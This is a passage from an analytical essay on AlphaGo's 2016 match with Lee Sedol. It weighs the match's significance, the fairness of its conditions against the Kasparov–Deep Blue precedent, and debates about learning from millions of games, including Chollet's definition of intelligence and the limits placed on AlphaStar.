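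Many researchers thought AlphaGo's methods mattered more than the score. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Conn that AlphaGo was the first clear hybrid of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) and algorithmic search. He considered it "a more significant advance than even IBM's DeepBlue" as AI research. Rossi thought the techniques seemed general enough to use outside games. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argued in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that the technology behind Deep Blue's 1997 win had proved useful for little besides chess, while AlphaGo captured some elements of human intuition. He expected that to have far-reaching consequences.

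Some of the praise went too far. After game 1, Russell told Conn (2016), in *The Human Dethroning Continues*, that AlphaGo's ability to evaluate positions made it better than all previous programs even with search turned off. DeepMind's own ratings don't support this, since they put the policy network without search about 400 points below the best rival program. It still beat some well-known programs, which is remarkable for a system that doesn't look ahead.

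The contrast with Deep Blue also needs qualifying. AlphaGo relied on human expertise too, and not only for its first training games and hand-chosen inputs. David Silver and Aja Huang, who led the work, had years of experience with Go programs, which shaped their choice of methods. But the expertise built into Deep Blue included judgements about what makes a position good, whereas AlphaGo was given examples, a few facts about the stones and a training design, and had to work out those judgements itself. The argument from method rests mainly on this difference, which remains after these qualifications.

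In January, Selman's one reservation was that Deep Blue had beaten the best human player in the world and AlphaGo had not. The match in Seoul mostly resolved this. Lee had been the dominant player of the previous decade, but by March 2016 he was fourth in the world, according to Lynn, and had lost eight of his ten games against Ke Jie. AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie in 2017 was the strict counterpart to Kasparov's defeat, and Grace uses that match to date the point at which programs became stronger than any human.

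### Whether the jump was smaller than it looked

Brundage objected mainly to people comparing AlphaGo with programs made under very different conditions. One or two people had written most of the earlier programs, which ran on modest hardware. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 and far more computing power than any earlier Go program. One should expect faster progress when a large company puts far more money and talent into a problem than anyone has before.

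DeepMind's own tests support him on hardware. AlphaGo rated about 2,200 on the smallest set-ups and over 3,100 on the largest, so the same program went from amateur to professional strength just by running on more machines. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* later reported that the computing power used to train the largest AI systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2017, and AlphaGo appeared partway through that period.

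The other programs were improving too. Two Facebook researchers had added neural networks to their program darkforest, and with search it reached 5 dan on the KGS server, two or three grades higher than a few months earlier. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan there in January 2016. If DeepMind had never worked on Go, another program would probably have beaten a top professional within a few years.

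Whether AlphaGo broke a trend depends on which trend one draws. AI Impacts, a research group that examines the pace of technology, measures such breaks in its collection of case studies, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The size of a jump is the number of years by which a result arrived earlier than an extrapolation of past progress would predict. If a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contain no jump of more than ten years. Go is not among the finished case studies.

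Handicap stones give a rough measure of progress in Go. In 1998 programs lost even with 25 stones, and by 2012 they could beat a 9-dan with four. That is a gain of at least 21 stones in 14 years, or 1.5 a year, and at that rate programs would have needed no handicap by the end of 2014. By this estimate AlphaGo was slightly late, which fits Yamashita's forecast. But the handicap didn't change between 2012 and 2014, and extending that trend would never predict an even game. Stones are also harder to gain near the top, so assuming a constant rate favors the objection. With so few games to go on, one can defend either a moderate jump or no jump at all.

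There are good replies on the hardware. AlphaGo's rating of about 2,200 on the smallest set-ups was already higher than that of any other program, so the new methods contributed something before the large machines came in. Extra hardware also ran into diminishing returns. srconstantin (2017), in *performance trends in ai*, observes from DeepMind's results that exponential growth in hardware produced only roughly linear growth in Elo, and concludes that faster progress would need better algorithms. Part of this comes from the scale itself, on which equal steps multiply the odds of winning:

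odds of A beating B = 10^((rating of A − rating of B) / 400)

Each additional 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so even linear growth in Elo is a large improvement. But the pattern suggests that catching Lee by running an older program on more machines would have been very expensive. Nobody ran Crazy Stone on a cluster like DeepMind's, a test that would have settled how much of the difference came from hardware.

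Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, accepts part of the objection but draws the opposite lesson. Quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he says that AlphaGo contained only a little innovation compared with earlier AI technology "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". He argues that a new system can share nearly all its ingredients with older ones and still perform far better, so ability can jump even when techniques improve steadily. The same page raises the question of whether AlphaGo's strength also jumped inside DeepMind. If it rose steadily there from week to week, the progress looked sudden partly because outsiders saw AlphaGo's strength at only two points, October and March.

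Brundage still called the result impressive and argued only that people should be somewhat less surprised by it, which seems about right. His argument weakens the claim that AlphaGo appeared ten years ahead of its time, but AlphaGo still beat Lee, even if it did so with a large team and a lot of hardware behind it.

### Public and government reactions

Conn reports that more than 1.2 million people had watched on YouTube by the end of game 1, and Hassabis puts the audience for the whole match at over 200 million. Either figure is extraordinary for a board game, though the two measure different things, since most viewers were in East Asia and many watched on television.

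South Korea took the defeat hard. One newspaper headline referred to the "horrifying evolution" of artificial intelligence. Jeong Ahram, the lead Go correspondent of the daily *JoongAng Ilbo*, described the mood after a loss: "Last night was very gloomy. Many people drank alcohol." The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* repeats both quotations. *Fame in defeat for S. Korean Go grandmaster* (AFP, 2016) reports that Lee told a *JoongAng* journalist after game 5 that he felt ashamed as a professional and did not want to play a match like that again. He also thought AlphaGo played very well but was not "a God of Go". His win in game 4 had made him more popular than ever, and his name became the top search among young single women on Naver, the country's largest news portal.

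Several professionals were enthusiastic. Kim Seongryong (9 dan), who commentated in Korean, said that the match had taken Go players to areas they had never explored and that his own play had improved within a week. Redmond called AlphaGo "a work of art" after game 3. These reactions, from people who had spent their lives on the game, are some evidence that AlphaGo had done more than exploit an unprepared opponent. However, DeepMind selected them for its own account of the match and had little reason to include criticism.

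The Korea Baduk Association gave AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan rank right after the match. *Learning to Play* credits this rank to the Chinese association, but that association awarded its own only in May 2017, after the games against Ke Jie. In December 2016, the journal *Science* listed AlphaGo's win among the runners-up for its Breakthrough of the Year.

On 17 March, within two days of the match, President Park Geun-hye announced that the South Korean government would spend 1 trillion won on AI over five years. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* gives this sum as $840 million, and Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* gives it as $860 million. Some of the money would support a research centre that private companies were setting up near Seoul. Park said that Korean society was "ironically lucky" to have had the "AlphaGo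 shock" before it was too late.

South Korea's five-year plan appeared two days after the last game, so it was probably in preparation before the first one. The match may have affected the plan's size and certainly affected how President Park Geun-hye presented it. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, gave the match more credit in an article in the NZ Herald. He said the government had not paid much attention to AI before, and that investing in it had since become a popular catchphrase. He also thought Korea was well behind other countries, so the catchphrase had not yet led to much.

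China's main response came in July 2017, when the State Council published a plan to build a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. The plan came two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, and people often connect it with AlphaGo. But China already had AI policies in 2016, so Lee's defeat can be only one of several causes.

### The match ten years later

Assessments of the match in 2026 are mostly favourable. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, calls it "a pivotal event in the development of AI". In a statement for Hassabis's anniversary article, Lee describes AlphaGo as a "definitive preview of the AI era". He also admits that in 2016 he mistakenly expected an easy win and took the match for a casual experiment, as he had already written for Google in *8 years later*.

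Hassabis goes further and says that AlphaGo's win heralded the modern era of AI. This is more than the history supports. The boom in neural networks was under way by 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet won a major competition, and the language models behind today's chatbots developed mainly from the transformer, a 2017 network design that drew little on work on Go. Hassabis also runs DeepMind, and both 2026 statements appeared on its website.

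His more specific claims about later systems are easier to check, and some hold up much better than others. AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, clearly descends from AlphaGo because it also combines neural networks, tree search and self-play. AlphaProof is another real descendant. It writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, combining a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. A computer can check formal proofs for correctness, which gives the program a clear signal to learn from, much as wins and losses did in Go. AlphaProof and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

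Elsewhere Hassabis is less specific. He says that Gemini, the company's general model, reached gold-medal level in 2025 with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo", without specifying which parts it took from AlphaGo. He describes AlphaEvolve, a program that looks for better algorithms, as searching through computer code the way AlphaGo searched through moves. He also credits it with its own "Move 37 moment", a phrase that describes a surprising result but doesn't explain how the program works.

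The link people mention most often is to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and brought Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Hassabis writes that the win in Seoul convinced him the technology was ready for scientific problems, and he is well placed to describe his own confidence and priorities. But AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already determined, and it did not play games or search a tree of moves. The Taiwanese reporter 吳 (2026) is therefore wrong to say, in *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史* ("From beating a Go champion to solving scientific problems"), that DeepMind extended AlphaGo's learning through self-play to AlphaFold.

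Hassabis also thinks AlphaGo's creativity was limited. It found a new strategy in Go, but he would want a truly inventive system to come up with a game as deep and elegant as Go.

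## The case that the contest was unequal and the score proves less

Some South Koreans called the match unfair before it was over. With Lee two games down, people online asked whether any individual could compete with a huge technology company. Jeon Seok-jin, an information technology lawyer, complained that AlphaGo could draw on a massive database of moves from thousands of games. *The King of Go meets his match in a computer* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) reports that he accused Google DeepMind of "insulting the 2,600-year history of Go", a quotation it took from the Yonhap news agency.

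The stronger case against the match is that its conditions favored AlphaGo. DeepMind had rebuilt the program since its last published games and had not released the newer ones. Lee played alone against a network of machines that a whole team had built and tested. He also had to play five long games in a week, with much of South Korea watching, against an opponent that could not get tired or nervous. If he lost even one or two games because of these conditions, the score exaggerates how much better AlphaGo was. This argument does not depend on Jeon's claim, which was wrong because AlphaGo had no database to consult during play, or on the online critics' mistaken belief that Google had fed it every possible outcome.

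The Korea Baduk Association, which runs professional Go in South Korea, does not seem to have objected. *Google AI vs. Human* (2016), a notice from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, records that the association held the February briefing on the match jointly with Google. Lee also attended, so he knew the rules and schedule and had accepted them in public.

Lee's own comments mostly concern how he misjudged AlphaGo. After game 1 he said he was very surprised and had not known it would play "in such a perfect manner", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*. The remark reflects the gap in what each side knew about the other, though he didn't present it as a grievance. According to R&D World's *Game Not Over?* (2016), he said after winning game 4 that he had finally found weaknesses in the program, and after game 5 that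 it was not superior.

Lee later became more modest about his one win. In June 2020, the year after he retired, he told a television show that he had probably won it through luck, as Kim Seul-gi reported in *Lee Sedol*. He does not blame the unpublished games in any of these statements. His later view also does not fit well with the idea that fairer conditions would have reversed the result. By then, though, he had seen Go programs become far stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which may have changed how he remembered 2016.

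### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Chess players had already argued about the same thing, and their experience gives critics of the Seoul match a strong precedent. In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost the first game of a six-game match against IBM's Deep Blue. He studied how the program played, found weaknesses, and then won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by Schaeffer and Plaat, reports a consensus that he had grown stronger as the match went on and would have pulled further ahead in a longer one.

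By the rematch in May 1997, Kasparov's knowledge of Deep Blue was out of date. IBM's team had prepared in secret, and outsiders knew little more than that it had remade the chess chips and that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had been working on the program full-time since the previous August. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had toured the country playing exhibition games. Kasparov asked to study Deep Blue's other games, but IBM refused, according to Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. Much like Lee in 2016, he had a handful of games by an earlier version and no way of knowing how much the program had improved.

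IBM prepared Deep Blue for one particular opponent, which DeepMind is not known to have done with AlphaGo. Deep Blue had a large opening book, and its team had worked hardest on the openings they expected from Kasparov. They later wrote that "none of the Kasparov-specific preparation arose in the 1997 match". Kasparov had avoided his usual openings and followed the standard advice of the time for beating computers, which was to play slowly, avoid early fights and wait for the machine to misjudge the position. This worked only in game 1. Schaeffer and Plaat think he handicapped himself by choosing positions he had little experience of.

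So IBM's information about Kasparov made little direct difference, but his lack of information about Deep Blue probably hurt him. In game 2 he resigned a position he could have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks the opponent cannot escape. He told reporters the computer had played so brilliantly that he assumed it had ruled out the draw. In fact the line was too long for Deep Blue to see. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. With a draw in game 2 and the same results in the other games, the match would have ended 3–3.

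The last game is harder to interpret. Kasparov allowed a well-known knight sacrifice and resigned after 19 moves. One of his advisers called it a gamble that the computer would avoid giving up material. If so, he had misjudged his opponent again. Schaeffer and Plaat think he played two moves in the wrong order. He could also have prepared better from public sources. According to The Spectator's chess column (1997), another grandmaster, Timoshenko, had played the same line against a human and computer team. Timoshenko had published his analysis that March and concluded that Black could defend.

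*IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (Weber, 1997) reported that, after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov demanded a rematch at which the computer's previous games would be available. In an essay for Time magazine, *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he asked for ten games over twenty days, and for the records of ten Deep Blue games in advance, played against a neutral player or another computer with his representative present. He also wanted an independent organiser, because IBM had been "at once a player, organizer, arbitrator and sponsor". But he did not offer any of this as an excuse, and wrote, "It's my fault. I accepted the conditions."

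Patrick Wolff, a former American champion, dismissed the complaints. He told Weber that Kasparov was giving himself an excuse, and that "this is real chess". Schaeffer and Plaat were more sympathetic. They agreed that IBM's double role was awkward, though they noted that it hadn't bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won. They also didn't think the match had shown that Deep Blue was the better player. They thought Kasparov had played better chess but missed his chances, and that IBM had paid for a match with the champion that other challengers had to earn by beating strong players.

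IBM turned down the rematch and retired Deep Blue. The psychologist and chess master Christopher Chabris, who sat in the control room throughout the match, thought the machine had won fairly. But Chabris (2002) argued in *A Match for All Seasons* that a one-game margin is not definitive, and that without a rematch nobody could find out whether humans would adapt to the machine's style.

Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor, had a better chance to adapt to his opponent, the program Deep Fritz. In an extract published by Chess Tigers, he recalls preparing for the match with a version of Fritz on his laptop. He drew 4–4 in October 2002, and most experts still considered him the stronger player. Deep Fritz was a different program from Deep Blue and ran on more ordinary hardware, so the result doesn't show how Kasparov would have done with the same access. Kramnik also made human errors despite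 his preparation, losing one game to a terrible blunder and another by resigning a position he could have drawn. In 2006 he lost a second match to Deep Fritz 4–2. Deep Blue's critics had a good point about the 1997 match, but they could infer little from it about the future of chess.

### Seven kinds of fairness

In both matches, "unfair" referred to several different complaints. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes seven ways in which a person and a program can be unequal. Each can vary in degree, and some matter much more in one game than in another.

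| Dimension | What equality would require | Seoul, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Both sides perceive the game in the same way | Lee looked at the board; AlphaGo received the exact position as data, including liberties and ladders |
| Output | Both can act in the same ways and at the same speed | Aja Huang placed AlphaGo's stones, and both sides had the same clock |
| Experience | Both have played for the same time under the same conditions | AlphaGo had played tens of millions of games, and Lee had played since childhood |
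| Knowledge | Both have had access to the same knowledge that others compiled | AlphaGo had learned from human game records; Lee had teachers and books, but little on AlphaGo |
| Computing power | Both can calculate equally well | Many processors against one brain |
| Psychology | Emotion and fatigue affect both | They affected only Lee |
| Common sense | Both know the same things about the world | Lee knew far more, but Go hardly uses it |

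Differences in how AlphaGo and Lee took in the board and made their moves mattered little in Seoul. Canaan and colleagues note that a camera and a robot arm would not have made AlphaGo a better Go player or the match fairer. Such differences matter mainly in video games, where a program can react faster than any human, and developers have limited some later programs for that reason. The ladder information was only a small advantage, because a professional can read most ladders easily.

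Which side had more experience depends on whether we count games or time. AlphaGo had played vastly more games than Lee, but Canaan and colleagues ask about time. Lee had the advantage by that measure, since he had been playing for well over twenty years, whereas training the networks of AlphaGo Fan took about a month in all.

Canaan and colleagues count as knowledge what a player knows about both the game and the opponent. Neither side had an obvious advantage in Go knowledge, since Lee had learned from much better players than the amateurs in AlphaGo's training games. But he was badly off for information about his opponent. Canaan and colleagues ask whether a person who faces a program trained on human games shouldn't also be able to review many of the program's games, with a summary of the openings it plays most often and perhaps even its source code. Lee had only the five games by the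 much weaker October version. Old games are normally a decent guide to a human opponent, because a professional would hardly improve as much in five months as AlphaGo had, but they were a poor guide to AlphaGo.

Electricity use offers some support for the complaint about computing power. Canaan and colleagues suggest comparing it, among other measures, but warn that nobody can say how much of a brain's energy goes into the game. A graphics processor of the time drew roughly 200 watts, so the 176 in AlphaGo Fan would have used about 35 kilowatts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a thousandth of that.

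The extra machines could account for most of AlphaGo's margin in Seoul. AlphaGo Fan running on many machines won 77 per cent of its games against its single-machine version, which corresponds to a lead of 210 Elo points. Winning four games out of five corresponds to a lead of about 240. If the extra machines added as much to AlphaGo Lee, and if 4–1 reflected its true strength, a single machine would have been only about 30 points stronger than Lee Sedol and would have won perhaps 54 games in 100. Both assumptions are shaky, because AlphaGo Lee ran on different chips and differences measured between programs may be smaller against people.

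*King toppled by knights in the quest for computing holy grail*, a Times Higher Education review of a book on Deep Blue, describes the 1997 match as one human team beating another, with only one of them using a computer during play. One could describe the 2016 match in Seoul the same way. That description is fair about who deserves credit for the win but less accurate about how AlphaGo played, because nobody at DeepMind was choosing its moves.

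Psychology probably hurt Lee, though nobody can say by how much. *Fame in defeat for S. Korean Go grandmaster* observes that he was under great pressure and could not intimidate his opponent. Three major South Korean television networks broadcast the last game, which lasted about five hours. He had two rest days in the week, whereas Kasparov had asked for one after every game. AlphaGo's strangeness was also a problem. Lee said in 2024 that it lacked the "game rhythm" he was used to and that playing it felt like hitting a tennis ball against a wall, according to Asia Economy's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*. It also played so well that he felt alienated. Ke Jie, who lost to a later version, called psychology possibly "the weakest part of human beings", and Kasparov said after his last game against Deep Blue that he had been afraid.

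In Seoul the organisers set the komi to suit AlphaGo's training, a point higher than in Korea, so only Lee had to adjust. People usually have an advantage over programs in common sense, because they understand instructions and can apply what they know to new situations, but this didn't help Lee when AlphaGo had nothing new to adapt to. The extra point probably didn't decide any game. Even in game 5, the closest of his losses, Lee was behind by more than a point when he resigned.

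### Whether only a human-like machine could play fairly

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair opponent would have to be essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human history. They consider changing the conditions for either side, for example by giving the person more help. AlphaGo's search is a bit like trying out variations on spare boards, which tournament rules forbid, so perhaps Lee should have had spare boards too. But that argument would also allow him notes or his own Go program, and in the extreme case the same program would choose both sides' moves.

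Match rules could instead handicap the machine by banning search or networks trained on human games. But everything a computer does comes down to following instructions, so a determined critic could dismiss each method as mere calculation until no machine could win fairly. The rules could even require random errors to imitate nerves, but that would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player.

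All this is right about complete equality, but it is odd to demand that of a game. Canaan and colleagues themselves start from a more ordinary idea, that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Nobody thinks weightlifting is unfair to weak people, because strength is what it is meant to test. Skill at Go is largely judgement and calculation, which come from experience and study, and these made Lee a better player than Fan Hui. As Canaan and colleagues point out, people praise a human player for knowing more, calculating further or staying calmer, but call the same advantages unfair in a machine.

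The double standard has some justification. Human players have similar brains and lifespans, so a difference in their results is evidence about their talent and work. A program's results also depend on how many processors its owner can afford. This matters a great deal if we want to infer from the results who learns better or is more intelligent, and Canaan and colleagues mainly want to block that inference. They deny that success in any single game can show human-level intelligence, and they are surely right about AlphaGo, which could only play Go. But the source of the ability doesn't matter if the question is simply who plays better Go.

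The gap in what each side knew about its opponent was not part of AlphaGo's ability. AlphaGo would have had the same training, hardware and lack of nerves in any rematch, but the knowledge gap came from the secrecy around this match. It would have been smaller in a second match, because Lee could have studied his five games against the right version. Of AlphaGo's advantages, this one therefore has the best claim to being a circumstance that should not have affected the result.

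Information can be unequal between human players too. Chess and Go professionals keep new opening ideas secret, and an unknown newcomer sometimes beats a champion who has never seen the newcomer play. The win still counts, but other players then study the newcomer's games, and only later results show whether it came from surprise or real strength. Lee never got to play AlphaGo again, so there are no later games between them to test this.

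### What the score can still show

Five games is a small sample, even under perfect conditions. If two players are equally strong and the games are independent, a given player has a 6 in 32 chance, or about 19 per cent, of winning at least four of the five. A 4–1 score is statistically compatible with AlphaGo having anywhere from about a 28 to a 99 per cent chance of winning a single game. The score alone therefore could not establish that AlphaGo was stronger than Lee, or by how much.

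The order of the results doesn't show how much Lee would have gained from better information. He won game 4 after three games of learning how AlphaGo played, as one would expect if familiarity mattered. But he had already lost the match, so he may have been under less pressure, and he later attributed the win to luck. He lost game 5 even though he knew AlphaGo better by then and it made a clear mistake early on. DeepMind was also learning from the match. After game 4, Hassabis said the loss would help the company find the program's weaknesses, according to Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016).

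The imbalance most weakens claims about the size of AlphaGo's lead. We can't tell from the match whether Lee would have lost 4–1, lost 3–2 or won if he'd had fifty of AlphaGo's recent games to study. The match is also weak evidence that no human could have learned to beat this version. AlphaGo had far more games to learn from and far more computing power, so its win doesn't show that it learned better than a person or was more intelligent.

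The unequal information weakens the claim that AlphaGo played at the level of the best professionals much less. A strong player can lose a few points to surprise, or perhaps a game, but both players see the whole board, and an opponent still has to play well for 150 or 200 moves to take advantage. However little Lee had known beforehand, professionals could also review the games afterwards and judge the moves for themselves, and they found play of the highest class along with a few bad mistakes. Measuring the value of preparation would require letting a top player study the program first, as Shin Jin-seo could before his handicap match against KataGo in 2026.

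## Whether learning from millions of games was AlphaGo's strength or its weakness

Lee could have prepared better if DeepMind had let him study the program, but he could never have matched its experience. People disagree about what that gap shows. Some think practising far more than any human could is what machines are good for. Others think a player who needs millions of games must be a slow learner, and that Lee did something more remarkable by getting so close to AlphaGo with so few.

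### How many human careers

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, compare the two players directly. They are cognitive scientists who study how people learn so much from so little, and they estimate that Lee had played around 50,000 games in his life. A rough calculation gives nearly the same number. Five games a day for 27 years, from the age of six to Lee's age at the match, comes to:

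5 × 365 × 27 = 49,275 games

The 30 million self-play games used to train AlphaGo Fan's value network equal about 600 such careers. The 160,000 human games it started from equal more than three. The ratio was probably higher for AlphaGo Lee, which went through several rounds of retraining. Lake and colleagues, citing Silver, report that it effectively learned from 100 million games or more, which would be about 2,000 careers.

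Five games a day is a guess, but the exact number hardly matters, since halving it would only turn 600 careers into 1,200. The more serious problem is that counting games leaves out most of how a person learns Go. Lee had teachers, who can explain in a minute why a shape is bad, while a network has to learn this from the results of thousands of games. Professionals also replay other people's games, solve problems and try out variations in their heads, none of which is counted in the 49,275 games. A child who starts Go also already knows how to count, what surrounding something means and that an opponent has plans.

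The comparison also depends on whether we count games or positions. DeepMind took only one position from each of the 30 million games. At about 200 moves a game, Lee's 49,000 games contain nearly 10 million positions, so the value network trained on only about three times as many positions as he had played through. Counting positions makes AlphaGo look better than it should, because the computers had to play out all 30 million games to get the results. But it does show that much of the difference in games came from using only one position from each. The value network learned only who won each game, while Lee could go back over a loss and look for the move that caused it.

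Lake and colleagues also discuss the objection that all such comparisons are unfair because people bring extensive experience to any new task. Some researchers add that evolution gave the human brain the equivalent of an immense amount of training before birth. Lake and colleagues agree that people start with far more, and think this supports their case because machines would learn faster if they too began with some grasp of objects, causes and other people's goals. That is a good argument about how to build better learners, but a less convincing criticism of how AlphaGo learned from what it had. Nobody knows how many games a person with no other experience of the world would need to learn Go.

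### Why practice on this scale is useful

Canaan and colleagues end their paper on fairness by defending the machine's advantages. They argue that taking many actions a minute or drawing on vast amounts of information, which can seem unfair in a game, could be "extremely desirable" in practical work, because some problems involve more information than people could process. They also mention Haomiao Huang's similar reply to critics who complained that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, was too efficient at controlling many units at once. Huang said the research was meant to help with complex real problems, so it was good that the program had found a strategy that used its advantages.

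The same reasoning applies to AlphaGo's millions of games. A hospital choosing a program to read scans would not want one trained on only as many scans as a single doctor has seen. A program also needs to practice only once, because DeepMind could copy the trained networks to as many machines as it liked, whereas every new Go professional has to start from the beginning.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, go further and expect learning from experience to become the main way AI improves. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and Richard Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning, so both have spent their careers on this approach. They argue that a system which only imitates people, or learns only from human ratings, can improve only so far. If raters don't recognise a strategy as better, a system that relies on their ratings cannot discover it, whereas one that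 acts and observes the results can. Move 37 fits this argument well, since the network trained on human games assigned it a very low probability.

Silver and Sutton also think the training examples have to improve along with the learner, because a strong system soon outgrows any fixed method of producing them. Self-play improves the examples automatically, since a stronger program is also a stronger opponent. For tasks outside games, they suggest programs could learn from measurable results such as heart rates, exam marks or the strength of a new material.

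Silver and Sutton admit that programs like AlphaGo learned in simulators, on closed problems with a precise definition of success, and that the method did not carry over to the open-ended problems of the real world. Go is unusually well suited to mass practice because a computer can finish a fast game in moments, the rules stay the same, and the winner is never in doubt. By contrast, as Silver and Sutton note, a new drug needs trials that nobody can complete overnight. No company could run 30 million of them. In work like that, it matters a great deal how much a program learns from each attempt, and AlphaGo was weak in this respect.

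### Skill that data can buy

The best-known argument that success like AlphaGo's is little evidence of intelligence comes from François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can give a program as much skill as they like at a given task, either by building in knowledge of the task, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying unlimited training data. Both methods raise the program's score without making it any better at handling something new.

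Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. The definition covers a range of tasks and takes account of what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. In a much simplified form, for one task:

intelligence ∝ difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The top of the fraction increases as the test situations differ more from the training, and the bottom increases when the system starts with more relevant knowledge or needs more experience to reach the required skill. If two learners begin with the same knowledge and reach the same level at Go, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent by this measure. Lee and AlphaGo didn't begin with the same knowledge, so dividing 30 million by 49,275 doesn't show that Lee was 600 times as intelligent.

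Chollet also separates the system that learns from the program it produces. For a neural network that plays games, the training procedure is the learning system, and the finished network is what he calls a "skill program". AlphaGo probably learned nothing between games, so in Chollet's terms only Lee could acquire new skill during the match in Seoul.

Chollet illustrates how little intelligence a high score may require by describing a program that is just a large table of situations, each with a suitable action. For a new situation, the program looks up the most similar one in the table. With enough entries, it could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data. Chollet thinks the neural networks of 2019 were conceptually similar, because they could handle only situations close to those in their training.

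This comparison is hard to accept for Go. Canaan and colleagues give the number of possible positions as roughly 10^170, so 30 million examples cover practically none of them. Almost every position after the opening is new, and AlphaGo still had to judge it. Its networks must have learned patterns that hold across very different positions, and its search worked out consequences that no stored example contained. A weaker form of Chollet's point still holds, because generalising well within Go, as AlphaGo did, is much less than learning an unfamiliar task.

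He also explains well why people were so impressed. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess. A person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that are useful for many other things, so we reasonably take strong play as a sign of intelligence. We cannot make the same inference about a machine that became strong in another way. This is another reason to count experience as skill in a person but not in a program.

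*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees with Chollet that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" comes down to that. Chollet himself says that other definitions may be valid and that he wants one that is useful for research. He published his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, made up of small visual puzzles that assume only basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and space, so that practice and acquired knowledge help as little as possible. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that this ties the definition too closely to one kind of puzzle, and that the test may measure a talent for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

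Chollet and the defenders of mass practice disagree less than it seems. He accepts that skill is the right measure when the only goal is to do the task. By that standard, if DeepMind had only wanted a strong Go player, the number of training games would not count against AlphaGo. He objects to companies presenting wins at games as steps towards general AI. As evidence, he wrote in 2019 that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had, to his knowledge, found no application outside board games. This is no longer true, since AlphaProof has applied AlphaZero's method to mathematics.

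### Changed boards and rules

Changing the game is one way to test whether a player has learned Go or only a narrow skill. Lake and colleagues list many changes. People have played Go on boards from 9 by 9 to 38 by 38, and on triangles, hexagons and a map of Milton Keynes. The board can wrap round into a torus or form a cube. In First Capture Go, the first player to capture a stone wins, and in NoGo players try to avoid capturing anything. Other versions have four or more players, or count the seconds left on each player's clock towards the score.

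A skilled human would have to adjust to each of these but would not have to relearn Go from scratch. Lake and colleagues think this is because people understand Go as a game, with an opponent, a goal and rules, and see their strategies as ways of dealing with those rules, so if a rule changes, they can work out which strategies still make sense. Many of the variants would have required DeepMind to reprogram and retrain AlphaGo. Canaan and colleagues add the example of playing to lose, which a person understands at once.

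Lake and colleagues did not test this. They had no access to AlphaGo and give no results for professionals on unusual boards. A strong player might do worse on a torus than they suppose, because so much opening knowledge depends on corners and edges. But the match in Seoul offered some evidence for their view of AlphaGo. AlphaGo would have needed retraining to play with the Korean komi, while Lee simply adjusted to an unfamiliar one.

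Later developers partly solved the problem by making the training more varied. KataGo, an open-source Go program, trained on several board sizes and under several sets of rules, so it can switch between them, but its developers had to choose those variations in advance. AlphaZero is a stronger counterexample, because essentially the same training method produced excellent players of chess, shogi and Go. The method was still more general than the players it produced, since each had to be trained separately and the Go player could not use what it had learned to play chess.

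### Limits on machines in StarCraft II and Dota 2

After AlphaGo, companies turned to video games, where a machine's advantages are easier to see. In StarCraft II, two players build armies and fight in real time, and each must move a camera around the map to see different parts of it closely. By early 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, in private matches. It could see the whole map at once, except for areas hidden from its side. DeepMind then made the program move the camera as a human does, and Komincz beat it in a live match. One match can't show that the camera caused the loss, but DeepMind later confirmed in tests that using it weakened the program.

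Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues acknowledge in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that there is no agreed notion of fairness in real-time matches between people and computers. They settled the conditions for the full version of AlphaStar with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher. AlphaStar had to use the camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. It needed about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it saw, and it could react late to surprises because it decided in advance when to look again.

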